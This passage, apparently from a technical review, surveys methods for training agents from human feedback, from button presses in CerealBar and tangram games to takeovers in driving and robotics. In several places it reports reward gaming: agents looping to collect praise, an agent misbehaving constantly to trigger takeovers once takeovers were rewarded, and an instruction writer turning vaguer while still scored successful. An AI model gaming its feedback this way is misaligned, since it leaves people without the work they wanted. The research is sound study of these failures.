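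Two of the authors did the training, with fewer than 100 presses over 10 to 15 minutes. In the first task, the agent had to walk to a gold block in the middle of a room. A hidden score, used only for evaluation, gave 200 points for arriving and subtracted one for each step, so a failed attempt of 200 steps scored −200. Over five trials, Deep COACH and Deep TAMER both reached the block consistently after a few attempts, while the original COACH failed to reach it in some attempts. In the second task, the agent had to patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Over three runs, Deep COACH learned to do this, apart from a few lapses in which it cut across the middle. The Deep TAMER agent kept stopping. The windows of successive presses overlapped, which mixed up the credit for left and right turns, and the agent could get stuck alternating between the two.

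This shows little more than that the method can work. The trainers knew how the algorithm worked and had tuned its settings informally. They also slowed Minecraft to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react, which removed much of the problem the method is meant to solve.

A designer who sets a window or a fading rate is guessing about the trainer in advance. Zhu and colleagues instead have the program learn which actions lead to takeovers. It fits a penalty to every action so that stretches of driving that end in a takeover have a higher total penalty than stretches that do not, much as the reward model for GPT-3 learned its scores from pairs of answers. An action that is common in both kinds of stretch cannot explain the difference between them, so its penalty should be small. Because a distracted supervisor lets more errors pass, a comparison is fair only if the supervisor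 was at least as tolerant during the stretch that ended in a takeover as during the other one. Supervisors therefore give a rough estimate of how late they were, which they can do afterwards. In simulated driving and the control of a simulated humanoid, the method reduced crashes without a loss of performance.

### Eleven rounds of CerealBar

The largest of these experiments with live button presses uses the crudest rule for timing. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi had people lead a program through full games of CerealBar, in which the pair earns a point for every set of three cards that differ in colour, shape and number. Besides the "good" and "bad" buttons, the leader has a reboot button that ends a hopeless attempt and counts as a "bad". The program was first trained on 8,790 instructions from recorded games between humans. In each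 of eleven rounds, it played with people and was then retrained from scratch on all the data so far.

The reward for action i is

rᵢ = sign of the sum of all presses fⱼ for which wᵢ < tⱼ − d ≤ wᵢ₊₁.

Here wᵢ is the moment when the leader begins to see action i, press j is worth +1 or −1 and occurs at time tⱼ, and d is a fixed delay of 0.2 seconds. Suppose three actions start at 0.0, 0.7 and 1.4 seconds and the leader presses "good" at 1.5. Subtracting the delay gives 1.3, which lies between 0.7 and 1.4, so the second action gets the reward. Without the correction, the reward would have gone to the third action, which the leader had watched for only a tenth of a second. Because the rule keeps only the sign, five quick presses count as much as one. If a "good" and a "bad" cancel out, the action gets no reward.

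This rule gave a reward to 63.1% of actions. An action without a reward takes the reward of the next action that has one, up to eight actions later. In the example, the first action would take the second one's +1. A "bad" on the decision to stop does not spread backwards, presumably because someone who stops one step too early may have walked there correctly. The program also discards some feedback that the game shows to be doubtful, such as praise for picking up a card that makes the set invalid. These rules raised the share of actions with a reward to 82.2%. Suhr and Artzi checked 100 instructions by hand and found that about 7% of the rewards were wrong, no more than before.

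#### Training on the immediate reward

The follower learns as a contextual bandit, with a discount factor of zero. For each action a, given the instruction x and what the follower sees, o, the update follows

c · r · ∇ log π(a | x, o), with c = min(1, π_now / π_then).

The factor c is needed because most of the data come from earlier versions of the follower. Suppose an earlier version turned right with probability 0.5 and received a "bad", and the current version turns right with probability 0.01. Then c is 0.02, and the old punishment has little effect. Without this factor, training would keep pushing the probability towards zero, and since log π has no lower limit, the updates could grow out of control. For praised actions, c is capped at 1. Otherwise, an action whose probability had risen from 0.3 to 0.9 would get a weight of 3, and praise would reinforce it more strongly as it became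 more likely. Recorded human moves have r = 1 and c = 1, so learning from them is ordinary imitation.

Suhr and Artzi chose the zero discount mainly for practical reasons. Games with people are expensive, and bandit methods are known to need less data than methods that maximise a long-run total. The objective also resembles ordinary supervised learning, which makes training more stable and predictable. They also wanted a method that assumes little about how people behave, because players keep changing how they write instructions as they get used to the follower. Passing rewards back over eight actions extends feedback to the steps that led up to it, but the follower still does not weigh a step by what it makes possible later.

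#### Results, and who had improved

The eleven rounds included 3,368 games and 46,573 instructions, and cost about $16,000. The share of instructions that the follower carried out correctly, as judged by other workers afterwards, rose from 66.7% to 82.1%, with most of the gain in the first six rounds. The average score rose from 3.3 to 5.3 sets a game, and the share of actions that leaders marked as bad fell from 10.1% to 4.7%.

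Some of this improvement could have come from the players adapting. Over the rounds, they wrote fewer instructions that involved several cards at once, which are hard to follow, and referred less often to landmarks such as trees and ponds. Suhr and Artzi therefore deployed the first follower again alongside the last one, assigning players at random without telling them which they had. In these 571 games, the unchanged first follower got 70.4% of instructions right, 3.7 points more than in its original deployment, and the last one got 83.6%. So roughly a fifth of the apparent improvement came from people adapting, and the remaining 13 points came from the difference between the two agents.

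This simple control should be standard. However, the players came from a pool of 108 workers who had been learning to lead the successive versions, so their style may have suited the last follower better than the first. Testing with complete newcomers would settle this, and Suhr and Artzi list the arrival of new players as an open question. They also tested the follower on instructions that people had written for human partners in earlier games, so the writers could not have adapted them to the agent. On a strict measure, which requires the right cards and gives only partial credit for stopping in the wrong place, the follower's score rose from 39.7 to a peak of 46.4.

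#### What mattered in the design

In a second experiment, five variants of the follower each played 200 games a round. One variant learned from additional recorded games between two humans instead of feedback, receiving as many after each round as the others had played with people. Its accuracy was about the same as that of the variants that learned from button presses, until the recordings ran out after three rounds. The button presses from one game therefore improved the follower about as much as one recorded game did, and collecting them takes one human player instead of two.

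Dropping all negative feedback slowed learning: accuracy in the fourth round was 76.8%, compared with 81.0% with negative feedback included. A follower that started with a quarter of the demonstrations improved from 34.8% to 64.2% in five rounds, but players rated only 2% of its first games positively, which would hardly be acceptable in a commercial product.

Passing rewards backwards made little difference, although early trials had looked more promising. The variant without it was about two points behind in the third round and then caught up. Precise matching is less important than one might expect, at least in this game, probably because the follower moves slowly enough that most presses are matched to the right action anyway.

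The pay scheme also encouraged frequent feedback, because players could join and stay in a better-paid group only if they gave feedback on more than 75% of their instructions. Customers without such a rule would leave many more gaps, so the methods for filling them might matter more.

### What a discount of zero gives up

An agent that maximizes only immediate approval learns which step people like in each situation, but not the goal those steps serve. Knox and Stone showed this limitation in a small maze. People first trained agents to walk to a goal, under several discount factors, in a version of the task that restarted whenever the agent arrived. Knox and Stone then blocked the usual path. Of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99, 9 still found the goal by another route. One of 14 did so at 0.9, and none did at lower values. An agent with a discount factor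 of zero has learned only that people approved of walking up the corridor, which doesn't help when the corridor is blocked, so its trainer has to teach every detour separately.

The loss is smaller in CerealBar, where each new instruction tells the follower what the leader wants, but it may still have affected the results. Of the seven kinds of error that workers recorded, all except taking an inefficient route became rarer over the eleven rounds. One would expect this if each step of a roundabout path earns approval and the follower has no reason to prefer a shorter one, though Suhr and Artzi do not make this connection and there could be other causes.

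Raising the discount factor alone brings back the positive circuits described in the previous section, in which an agent repeats a loop to collect praise. Knox and Stone examined 42 agents that people had trained in a version of the maze task that ended at the goal, and found that 35 had learned a reward function containing such a loop.

GUIDE, the system with the mouse scale, nevertheless uses a discount factor of 0.99. It adds the trainer's score, between −1 and 1, to the game's own reward, which in the maze games is −1 for every step and +10 at the goal. Even constant full praise only cancels the step penalty, so the agent can't gain reward by lingering. After 10 minutes of feedback from the trainer and another 10 from a model that imitated the trainer, agents in the maze games had success rates up to 40 percentage points higher than those trained with an updated Deep TAMER. In bowling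 the methods were about equal. The comparison can't isolate the effect of looking ahead, because the Deep TAMER agents also didn't receive the game's reward and learned from occasional presses instead of a continuous score. The safeguard against loops also requires a programmed reward that marks the goal, which designers often lack.

Errors in the reward also do more harm when the agent looks ahead, because it plans around them. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) re-examined the scores from the GUIDE experiment and found that the same person often rated similar behaviour quite differently at different times. Instead of treating scores as absolute values, their program compares only scores given within the same 5 seconds, when a trainer's standard has little time to drift. Ten scores yield 45 comparisons, and any difference below 5% of the scale counts as a tie. The program fits a reward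 model to each person's comparisons, and in a second version the models of all 50 people vote on which of two stretches of play was better. In the more complex games, agents trained on the pooled votes did better than agents trained on a detailed reward that experts had written by hand.

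## Reading feedback from what people say and do next

Unlike the paid leaders in CerealBar, customers have little reason to press a rating button. But someone whose request has gone wrong may rephrase it, complain, undo the result or turn to something else. This behaviour is implicit feedback, meaning that it contains information about the agent's performance even though the person did not intend it as a rating.

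Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) make the main argument for learning from this feedback in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*. They argue that people respond to failure in a few ways that hardly vary from task to task, so recognising these responses takes little expertise. A passer-by who hears "no, not that one, try again" can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing what the task is. Similarly, a language model should be able to recognise from a person's reply that it has failed, even at a task it cannot do. It could then grade its own past work without hired annotators or a stronger model.

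An agent can't read feedback from people's reactions if they don't react. Users may leave without replying to the agent's last answer because they have given up or because they got what they wanted. Chen and colleagues therefore drop the last action of every conversation. They tested the idea in a game where players who went idle forfeited their pay, so few people walked away. In a commercial product, the dropped answers could include many of the worst ones.

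Reactions can also be ambiguous. A polite user may say "okay, thanks" to a useless answer, and a program that takes "okay" for approval will learn to give more such answers. A game discourages people from accepting bad answers, because a player who lets mistakes pass will lose. Speakers in the game still sometimes accepted a wrong pick and moved on, for instance when the program had accidentally picked another correct figure. A program can also make the opposite mistake and read a new request as a rephrasing of the last one. In the game, the program sometimes took a description of the next target for a complaint about the last pick.

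Sarcasm is a harder case because it undermines the idea that judging a reply takes no skill at the task. "Brilliant, just what I needed" is praise after a good answer and scorn after a bad one, so a reader who can't tell the two answers apart may misread the reply. Sarcasm is probably rare among people typing against the clock for a bonus, so the game is a mild test in this respect too.

### Learning to pick tangrams

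Tangrams are abstract figures made of simple geometric pieces. One figure might pass for a bat, a lower-case w or a spaceship. In the game, two players see the same ten tangrams in different orders. The speaker, always a person, knows which three to five of them are the targets and describes them in writing, usually over several turns. The listener, a program, selects and deselects figures. It does not know how many targets there are, so it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible selections. The pair wins if the listener has selected exactly the targets within ten turns each. The speaker sees wrong picks in red.

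The listener is Idefics2, an open model with eight billion parameters that accepts pictures and text. With only a few examples in its prompt, it did no better than chance, so Chen and colleagues first trained it on 90 successful turns from games between humans, plus some invented requests to undo a pick.

The feedback decoder is the original model, without this training. After each round of games, it reads the listener's recent actions and the speaker's replies, and answers in one word whether the latest reply was positive or negative feedback. According to the prompt, corrections and words such as "no" or "undo" are often negative, "yes", "good" or simply moving on is often positive, and the decoder should lean towards negative when a reply sounds neutral. A second version of the prompt also allows "neutral" as an answer. This is a clean test of the argument because both versions include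 only the conversation and not the pictures, so the decoder cannot check whether the listener chose the right tangram.

The experiment compared three ways of training on the verdicts:

- Filtered fine-tuning trains the listener to imitate the actions that received a positive verdict, and discards the rest.
- A policy gradient changes the listener's parameters in the direction c · R · ∇ log P(a | x), where a is the action and x the conversation and pictures so far. The reward R is 1 for a positive verdict, 0 for a neutral one and −0.1 for a negative one. As in CerealBar, the factor c weakens a punishment as the action becomes less likely. For positive rewards, c is 1.
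- KTO, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, makes actions with positive verdicts more probable and actions with negative verdicts less probable. It needs only a verdict on each action, not pairs of answers to compare.

Combining these with the two decoders gave six listeners. In each round, every listener played about 330 games with people and then trained on all the games it had played so far. The whole experiment took four weeks, 7,230 games and $11,180. The starting listener won 31.4% of its games. In the third round, the six listeners won these shares:

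| Training method | Positive or negative | Positive, neutral or negative |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered fine-tuning | 78.7% | 74.0% |
| Policy gradient | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| KTO | 46.9% | 66.1% |

The best listener continued for three more rounds. Its win rate stalled at about 77% for two rounds, then reached 81.9% in the sixth. Pairs of humans won all 50 of their games. In the last round, Chen and colleagues also retested the starting listener, which won 33.0% of its games, so the speakers' growing experience explains almost none of the gain.

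The speakers also contributed by noticing the listener program's wrong picks and having it correct them. This let the program win 82% of its games even though, by the last round, it did exactly what a human annotator would have done in only 52% of turns, up from 31% at the start. Human listeners did so in 79% of turns.

#### How far to trust the verdicts

Annotators checked about 1,000 turns per round. They judged the speaker's reaction to be positive or neutral in more than 90% of the turns where the decoder gave a positive verdict. Negative verdicts were less reliable. About 15% of all verdicts were negative even though the speaker was satisfied. In the early rounds, negative verdicts outnumbered positive ones by two or three to one, so roughly one negative verdict in five was wrong.

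This may partly explain why the listeners that also trained on negative verdicts did worse. A negative verdict is also less informative, because it rules out one selection and leaves hundreds of others. Dropping negative feedback slowed learning in CerealBar, but there the follower has only a few possible moves, and the leaders meant their presses as ratings. KTO's poor results could also be due to how its listeners were trained, since they continued from the previous round's version while the others started afresh each time. One KTO listener began to produce meaningless commands such as "Deselect select", and its play remained poor even with a filter removing them.

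Chen and colleagues also report how often three annotators agreed with one another. The annotators agreed on whether the speaker was satisfied in 93% of cases and on whether the listener had acted correctly in 85%, which suggests that a reaction is somewhat easier to judge than an action. They agreed on the exact action the listener should have taken in only 65% of cases, but that question has far more possible answers.

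A bigger reason for caution is that red marks always showed speakers at once when a pick was wrong, so their replies were good evidence about the pick. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine often can't tell a wrong answer from a right one and may thank it for either. A decoder can't correct such mistakes, because it only recovers what people think of an answer.

### What a follower's route reveals

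The tangram decoder reduces each reply to a grade, even when the reply contains a better description of the target. Some reactions can supply a corrected example instead. *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior* is the CerealBar study in which the program leads and a person follows. A planner selects the cards each player should collect, and a neural network writes instructions for the follower's part. The follower never sees the plan. After each instruction, the follower answers two yes-or-no questions. The first asks whether they carried out the whole instruction and found everything correct, and the second asks whether it was well written.

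Suppose the plan is for the follower to fetch a red card, the instruction is "take the card by the pond", and the follower takes a blue card there and answers yes to both questions. The instruction described the plan poorly but the follower's route well, so the program stores the instruction with that route as a positive example. When a route also carries out the plan, the program stores the instruction with the plan as a second positive example. If either answer is no, it stores the instruction with the plan as a negative example.

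Over 14 rounds and 1,445 games, the share of instructions that led followers to do what the plan required rose from 44.7% to 79.3%. The starting network, used again in the last round, scored 45.1%, so the rise was not simply due to followers getting better at guessing what instructions meant. A variant that ignored the two questions and learned only from where people went did about as well on this measure, although its followers were less likely to report that everything was correct. In a separate comparison, learning from followers gave better overall results than training on an equal amount of data from games in which humans wrote the instructions.

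A route shows whether the follower succeeded, but not how much effort it took. The network increasingly left out landmarks that a follower needed to find the card. Of 100 faulty instructions sampled from each round, 8 were too vague in the first round and 26 in the last. But faulty instructions fell from 68.5% to 26.8% of the total over the same period, so vague ones rose only from about 5.5% to 7% of all instructions. A likely cause is that people with a vague instruction look around until they find the card. Their route ends in the right place, so the program counts the instruction as a success.

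### Turning comments into a reward function

A comment can also reveal what a person wants in situations the agent has not met yet. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, by Sumers, Ho and colleagues, uses a game in which a learner steers a robot to collect coloured shapes, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher can see the values. The learner has eight seconds to collect shapes, and then the teacher can type anything they like.

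The program splits each comment into a sentiment score ζ and a set of features f that the comment is about. It assumes that

ζ ≈ f · w,

where w contains the values the teacher attaches to the features, and it improves its estimate of w after every comment. The hard part is finding f, which depends on the kind of comment:

- "Keep it up excellent" is about what the robot has just done, so f covers everything it collected.
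- "Top left would have been better" is about an alternative, so f covers the objects in that corner.
- "I think Yellow is bad" is about a feature, so f is yellow alone.

A standard sentiment tool scored these comments +17, +17 and −16. If the robot had collected three pink squares and a blue circle, the praise would mean that ¾ of the value of a pink square plus ¼ of the value of a blue circle is about 17, but the robot couldn't tell from this which of them the teacher liked. The remark about yellow gives a value for yellow directly. Human teachers seem to use this difference, since they tended to describe features at first and switched to simple praise or criticism as the learner's score improved.

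Sumers and colleagues paired 148 people with three versions of the program. The plain version averaged 34.7% of the best possible score over ten levels. A second version reached 42.8% by adding two assumptions about conversation. It assumed that a teacher who mentions a feature without saying whether it is good, as in "pink circles", is probably recommending it, and that features the teacher doesn't mention are probably not worth collecting. Human learners reached 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their score. The third version, a neural network trained on earlier conversations, scored 35.0%. It misread negative descriptions such as the one about yellow, which were rare in its training data.

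The programs learned less from recorded comments that teachers had written to human learners than from live teaching; the second version, for example, scored 38.2% with the recorded comments. The advantage of live teaching grew from level to level, as expected if comments help most when they address the learner's own latest mistake. However, the method is hard to transfer because the first two versions rely on hand-written lists of words for this game's colours, shapes and corners.

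### Facial reactions

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to learn from people's reactions without using words. They filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi, which earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings, and they knew that their reactions were being recorded, but not why. Because the researchers knew the points for every event, they could train a network to predict them from the viewer's face and head movements around the time of the event. The network received no information about the game, so it could in principle work with other tasks.

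The faces gave a weak signal. Six of the researchers tried to rank the three kinds of event by watching the faces, and only one did reliably better than chance. The network also beat chance on recordings it had not trained on. In a live test with ten new viewers, the taxi used their faces to update its estimate of what earns points, and it did better than a random driver in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the ranking it rated most likely at the end was one that leads to the best driving. This is a modest success, since three kinds of event have only six possible rankings.

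Cui and colleagues then slightly adapted the same network to interpret reactions to a robot arm sorting drinks cans from other objects. They pooled the reactions of 14 viewers to rank eight recorded attempts, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.70 with the correct one, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 14 had also supplied training data in the taxi task. The viewers had only the robot to watch, but someone using an agent at work may be reacting to something else, such as an email. Even a smile directed at the agent can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration.

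### Recovering a hidden reward without labels

All these methods start with some knowledge of what reactions mean, such as a language model's knowledge of English or faces labelled with points. Interaction-grounded learning is a theory of what an agent can learn without such knowledge. One application would be a smart speaker that has to learn how its own owner shows pleasure or annoyance. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) sets out the problem as a contextual bandit. The agent sees a situation x, takes an action a and observes a reaction y. A hidden reward r is 1 if the person is satisfied and 0 if not. The agent has to learn a policy π together with a decoder ψ, which turns each reaction into a guess at the reward.

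Maximising the decoded reward does not work, because a decoder that calls every reaction good gets a perfect score. Xie and colleagues therefore maximise the improvement over a policy known to be bad, such as choosing at random. They also assume that, given the reward, the reaction does not depend on the situation or the action. A satisfied person then reacts in the same way whatever the agent did to satisfy them. The average decoded reward of a policy is

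V(π, ψ) = V(π) · E[ψ | r = 1] + (1 − V(π)) · E[ψ | r = 0],

where V(π) is its true average reward. Under the assumption, the two expected values are the same for every policy, so subtracting the bad policy's decoded reward leaves

V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) · Δψ.

Here Δψ is how much higher the decoder scores satisfied people's reactions than dissatisfied people's. The agent can measure the left side, and the right side is the true improvement multiplied by a number that does not depend on the policy.

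The product is also positive if the decoder swaps approval and disapproval and the policy is worse than random. The theory excludes this case by assuming that random actions fail most of the time. For example, an agent might choose among ten buttons, only one of them right, for a user who hums when satisfied and taps the table when not. Random choice produces hums 10% of the time, and an agent that treats humming as approval can raise this to 100%, a gain of 0.9. An agent that treats tapping as approval can gain only 0.1, because random choice already produces taps 90% of the time. The larger gain therefore identifies the correct reading. With two buttons, both readings offer a gain of 0.5, so the agent can't tell approval from annoyance.

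#### When the reaction depends on the action

*Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the independence assumption fails. A person thinks of a number, a program displays its guess, and a brain scan records the person's response. The scan reflects the number on the screen as well as whether the guess was right.

In a simplified example, a program guesses a number from 1 to 10. The person's reaction is the same number if the guess is wrong and the next number up if it is right, with 1 following 10. Anyone who knows the guess can tell from the reaction whether it was right, but the decoder in the 2021 method receives only the reaction. If the program always guesses right, the reactions are spread evenly over the ten numbers, just as they are under random guessing, so the measured gain is zero. If the program always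 guesses 1, the reaction is 1 in nine rounds out of ten, compared with one in ten under random guessing. A decoder that treats 1 as approval then reports a gain of 0.8, so the method scores a program that is right only a tenth of the time above one that is always right.

The 2022 version learns a separate decoder for each action, so reactions may depend on the action. But for a given action and reward, reactions must be the same in every situation. That is a problem for services with many users, because the situation includes who the user is.

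#### When people react differently

Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)*, allow each person to react in their own way, as long as they express satisfaction the same way whatever the agent does. One reader might click when satisfied, while another might linger on the page. The method uses the reaction to estimate which action the agent took. Suppose the agent shows one of ten articles at random, and the reader likes only one of them. If the reaction expresses satisfaction, the agent must have shown that article, so its probability rises from 10% to 100%. If not, the agent showed one of the other nine, each with a probability of about 11%. The method counts a reaction as satisfaction if it makes the agent's action more than twice as probable as it was beforehand. In a simulation with 100 users and 100 words, half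 the users gave every word the opposite meaning from the other half, and the method separated the two groups cleanly.

On data from a real image recommender, the method sometimes maximised obviously negative reactions. The agent used rarity to identify good reactions, but people ignore most of what a recommender shows them, so strong dislike can be as rare as satisfaction. Maghakian and colleagues added indifference as a third state and had the designer specify some reactions that are definitely negative, so the agent does need a few labels.

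Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward*, gave the first proof that learning works when reactions differ between people. The proof assumes that the probabilities of each of K actions satisfying a given person add up to at most α, where α is less than K/2. The best action must satisfy that person with a probability greater than α / (K − α), which is 25% for ten actions and α = 2. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall from the best policy then shrinks with the cube root of the number of rounds, so a thousand times more rounds make it about ten times smaller. The proof also assumes that, for a given person, the reaction reveals the reward without error. A user who says "okay, thanks" to good and bad answers alike violates this condition, and more data does not solve the problem.

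These results cover single actions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends them to interactions of several steps with one reaction at the end, such as a booking assistant that first asks a clarifying question. Some conversations reach a point where every action leaves the person equally satisfied or dissatisfied. Reactions can't show how good or bad such a point is, so the designer has to supply its value. In a simulation where 30% of users reversed the meaning of the feedback, the agent reached an average reward of about 0.7, close to the maximum of 0.729. It reached 0.95 out of 1 on restaurant and cinema bookings, using existing dialogues to which a language model had added wrong answers. The theory assumes that the final reaction doesn't depend on how the conversation reached its last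 state. This assumption could easily fail with live users, since someone who has answered five clarifying questions may react coldly even to a correct booking.

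## Corrections and takeovers as feedback

A person watching an agent can take the controls, correct a mistake and hand the controls back. Researchers call this an intervention, or a takeover. It is common in driving and robotics, where mistakes can break things. A programmer does much the same when they revert a coding tool's edit and rewrite the line.

An intervention may be evidence that the agent's last actions were bad, that the person's own actions are good, and that the agent was behaving acceptably while the person left it alone. Any of these can be false while the others are true. A driver who brakes a second before a crash is right that something had gone wrong, but hard braking is a poor example of how to drive, and the driver may have been looking elsewhere until then, in which case not braking earlier wasn't a sign of approval. The algorithms differ mainly in which of these three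 inferences they rely on.

### Copying the person's actions

Plain imitation learning trains a policy to copy recordings of an expert, and its errors tend to compound. In driving, for example, a small steering error takes the car somewhere the expert never went, where the policy has no example to copy, so the next error is larger. DAgger, a method from 2011, reduces the problem by collecting the expert's actions in situations the policy gets into. At each step, it uses a weighted coin toss to choose whether the expert or the policy steers.

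In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that randomly switching control between the person and the program spoils data from human experts. Drivers whose steering only sometimes takes effect feel a lag, overcorrect and gradually change how they drive. In the human-gated version, the person decides when to take over and keeps full control until handing it back. The program adds the person's actions during takeovers to the earlier recordings and retrains the policy on all of them.

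The task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the human-gated policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that the test included too little driving to support firm conclusions. In simulation, DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner steered more of the time.

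The timing of the takeovers also helped identify risky positions. The policy consists of several networks, and the program measures doubt by how much they disagree. It calculated a threshold from the doubt recorded at the later takeovers. A simulated car that started in a position where doubt was above this threshold collided about 12 times as often per metre as one that started where doubt was below it. But the policy itself learned nothing from the timing, or from what the car did between takeovers.

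### The takeover as a penalty

Seeing that something is going wrong is often easier than fixing it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses a person's decision to step in as the reward signal. The step just before a takeover gets −1 and every other step gets 0. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns to avoid takeovers. Its data includes the person's actions, but it isn't trained to copy them.

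Most of the tests used programs as supervisors. In one task, a simulated two-legged walker learned from a supervisor that could score only 20% of the reference score. RLIF reached 103%, compared with 12% for HG-DAgger. A separate and much better value function determined when this supervisor stepped in, so its timing was far better than its actions. When the same supervisor stepped in at random, RLIF's score fell to 19%. With an excellent supervisor, random timing barely lowered the score, presumably because the supervisor's actions were worth learning from. RLIF therefore needs either good timing or good corrections. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole, with a 100% success rate.

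The reward doesn't measure progress on the task, so a car that stayed parked would get a perfect score if nobody objected. The method works only if people also step in when the agent does nothing.

### Spreading values to the quiet stretches

Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, use all three readings. During a takeover, their program records both what the person does and what the agent would have done. It trains a value function Q to give the person's action a value of +1 and the agent's action a value of −1, by minimising

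(Q(s, a_person) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_agent) + 1)².

For every step, with or without a takeover, it also minimises

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²,

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. This is standard value learning with the reward left out. It carries the values from the takeovers back to the steps that led there. The policy then chooses the action with the highest value.

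Take a car that makes one decision a second, with a parked car blocking its lane and γ = 0.9. The agent drives straight on at 30 metres and again at 20. At 10 metres it is about to do the same, but the driver takes over and brakes hard. Ignoring whatever happens afterwards, the three methods learn the following:

| Action | HG-DAgger | RLIF | Proxy values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at 30 m | Nothing | −0.9 | 0.81 |
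| Straight on at 20 m | Nothing | −1 | 0.9 |
| Straight on at 10 m (planned only) | Nothing | Nothing | −1 |
| Braking at 10 m | Copy it | 0 | 1 |

The same takeover can lower or raise the value of the approach that led to it, depending on the method. RLIF gives the approach a value of −1. If the car later tries changing lanes at 20 metres and nobody takes over, that option has a value of 0, so the car learns to go round. Proxy value propagation raises the value of the approach because the approach leads to a place where a good action is known. The car learns to drive up to the obstacle and brake, and nothing in particular favours changing lanes earlier unless a driver demonstrates it.

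Peng and colleagues tried a simpler design that gave the agent a reward of +1 for every step under human control. The agent learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would always take over.

They tested the full method with human supervisors in several driving simulators. In MetaDrive, the trained cars then drove alone on roads they had not seen:

| Method | Training steps | Driven by the person | Crashes in training | Success rate |
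|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 40,000 | 37% | 77 | 86% |
| The same without spreading values | 40,500 | 34% | 70 | 22% |
| HG-DAgger | 51,000 | 76% | 56 | 5% |
| TD3, with a designed reward and no person | 1,000,000 | 0% | 1,740 | 70% |

This version of the method builds on TD3, a standard algorithm. SAC, another standard algorithm, reached 82% with a million steps, so the method improves the final driving less than it reduces training time and crashes. Training took about an hour in MetaDrive and 16 minutes in the game Grand Theft Auto V. The supervisors were five students, and the rival methods had few runs. Copying worked poorly on these roads however the data was collected, since plain imitation of 30,000 human steps reached only 7%.

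In CARLA, another simulator, discarding the agent's uninterrupted driving cut the success rate from 73% to 33%. That driving is clearly useful for training, but the reason may not be that it signals the person's approval, since it also shows how the car responds to its controls.

### Robots with a goal of their own

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) adds a reward for completing the task itself. Its system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and a classifier that recognises from camera images when the task is done. The robot is rewarded only for success, apart from a small penalty for needless gripper movements. While it practises, an operator can take over with a 3D mouse. The system stores these corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of every training batch from that store. A takeover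 is therefore neither rewarded nor penalised in itself, and the value of the person's actions depends on whether they lead to success.

On most tasks, including inserting a memory card and fitting part of a car dashboard, the robots succeeded in all 100 test trials after one to two and a half hours of training. Threading a timing belt took six hours of training. Policies trained by imitation, mostly with HG-DAgger and a matching number of episodes and takeovers, had an average success rate of 49.7%. The share of steps under human control fell to zero with HIL-SERL but did not fall steadily with HG-DAgger. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, HIL-SERL's learning algorithm succeeded 48% of the time on the memory card and 0% on the dashboard. It still reached 100% at flipping an object in a pan, a movement too fast for anyone to correct midway.

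Later work has aimed to reduce the hours. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes on five tasks, such as unscrewing a cap and routing cables. Like RLIF, the program penalizes the steps before a takeover. It also keeps the robot close to actions that people have taken, but lets it choose freely among them. In the same amount of time, HIL-SERL reached success rates of 0% to 17%. HG-DAgger did better than HIL-SERL on every task, with rates of 5% to 87%.

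This reversal probably depends on training time. Copying people's corrections helps an agent improve quickly at first, but the quality of those corrections limits how well it can eventually perform. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) describes a task in which HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as poor corrections accumulated, while a method that balanced imitation against reward held 100% after an hour. In the cable task, ReF-HIL reached 90% success after 70 minutes, but only 45% with an added penalty for departing from human-like actions, although each figure comes from a single training run.

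### When people actually step in

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) examined when eight people took over from simulated robot arms they were supervising, across 24 training runs. They tended to take over when the robot's progress had stalled or reversed over the preceding steps. Measured against a well-trained policy, the robot's actions at the moment of takeover were hardly worse than its actions at other times. Takeovers therefore gave a less clear signal for these methods than they would have if people had stepped in when, and only when, the agent was about to make a mistake.

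This suggests that people would not leave a parked car alone for long, which helps RLIF. But it also means the last step before a takeover is often not the one at fault. Stalled progress is also a weak predictor of takeovers. A rule based on it caught 61% of them, but only 17.5% of its alarms were correct, compared with 11% for a rule based on bad actions and 8% for chance. The participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If they were instructed to do this, the instructions partly account for the main finding.

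#### Late takeovers

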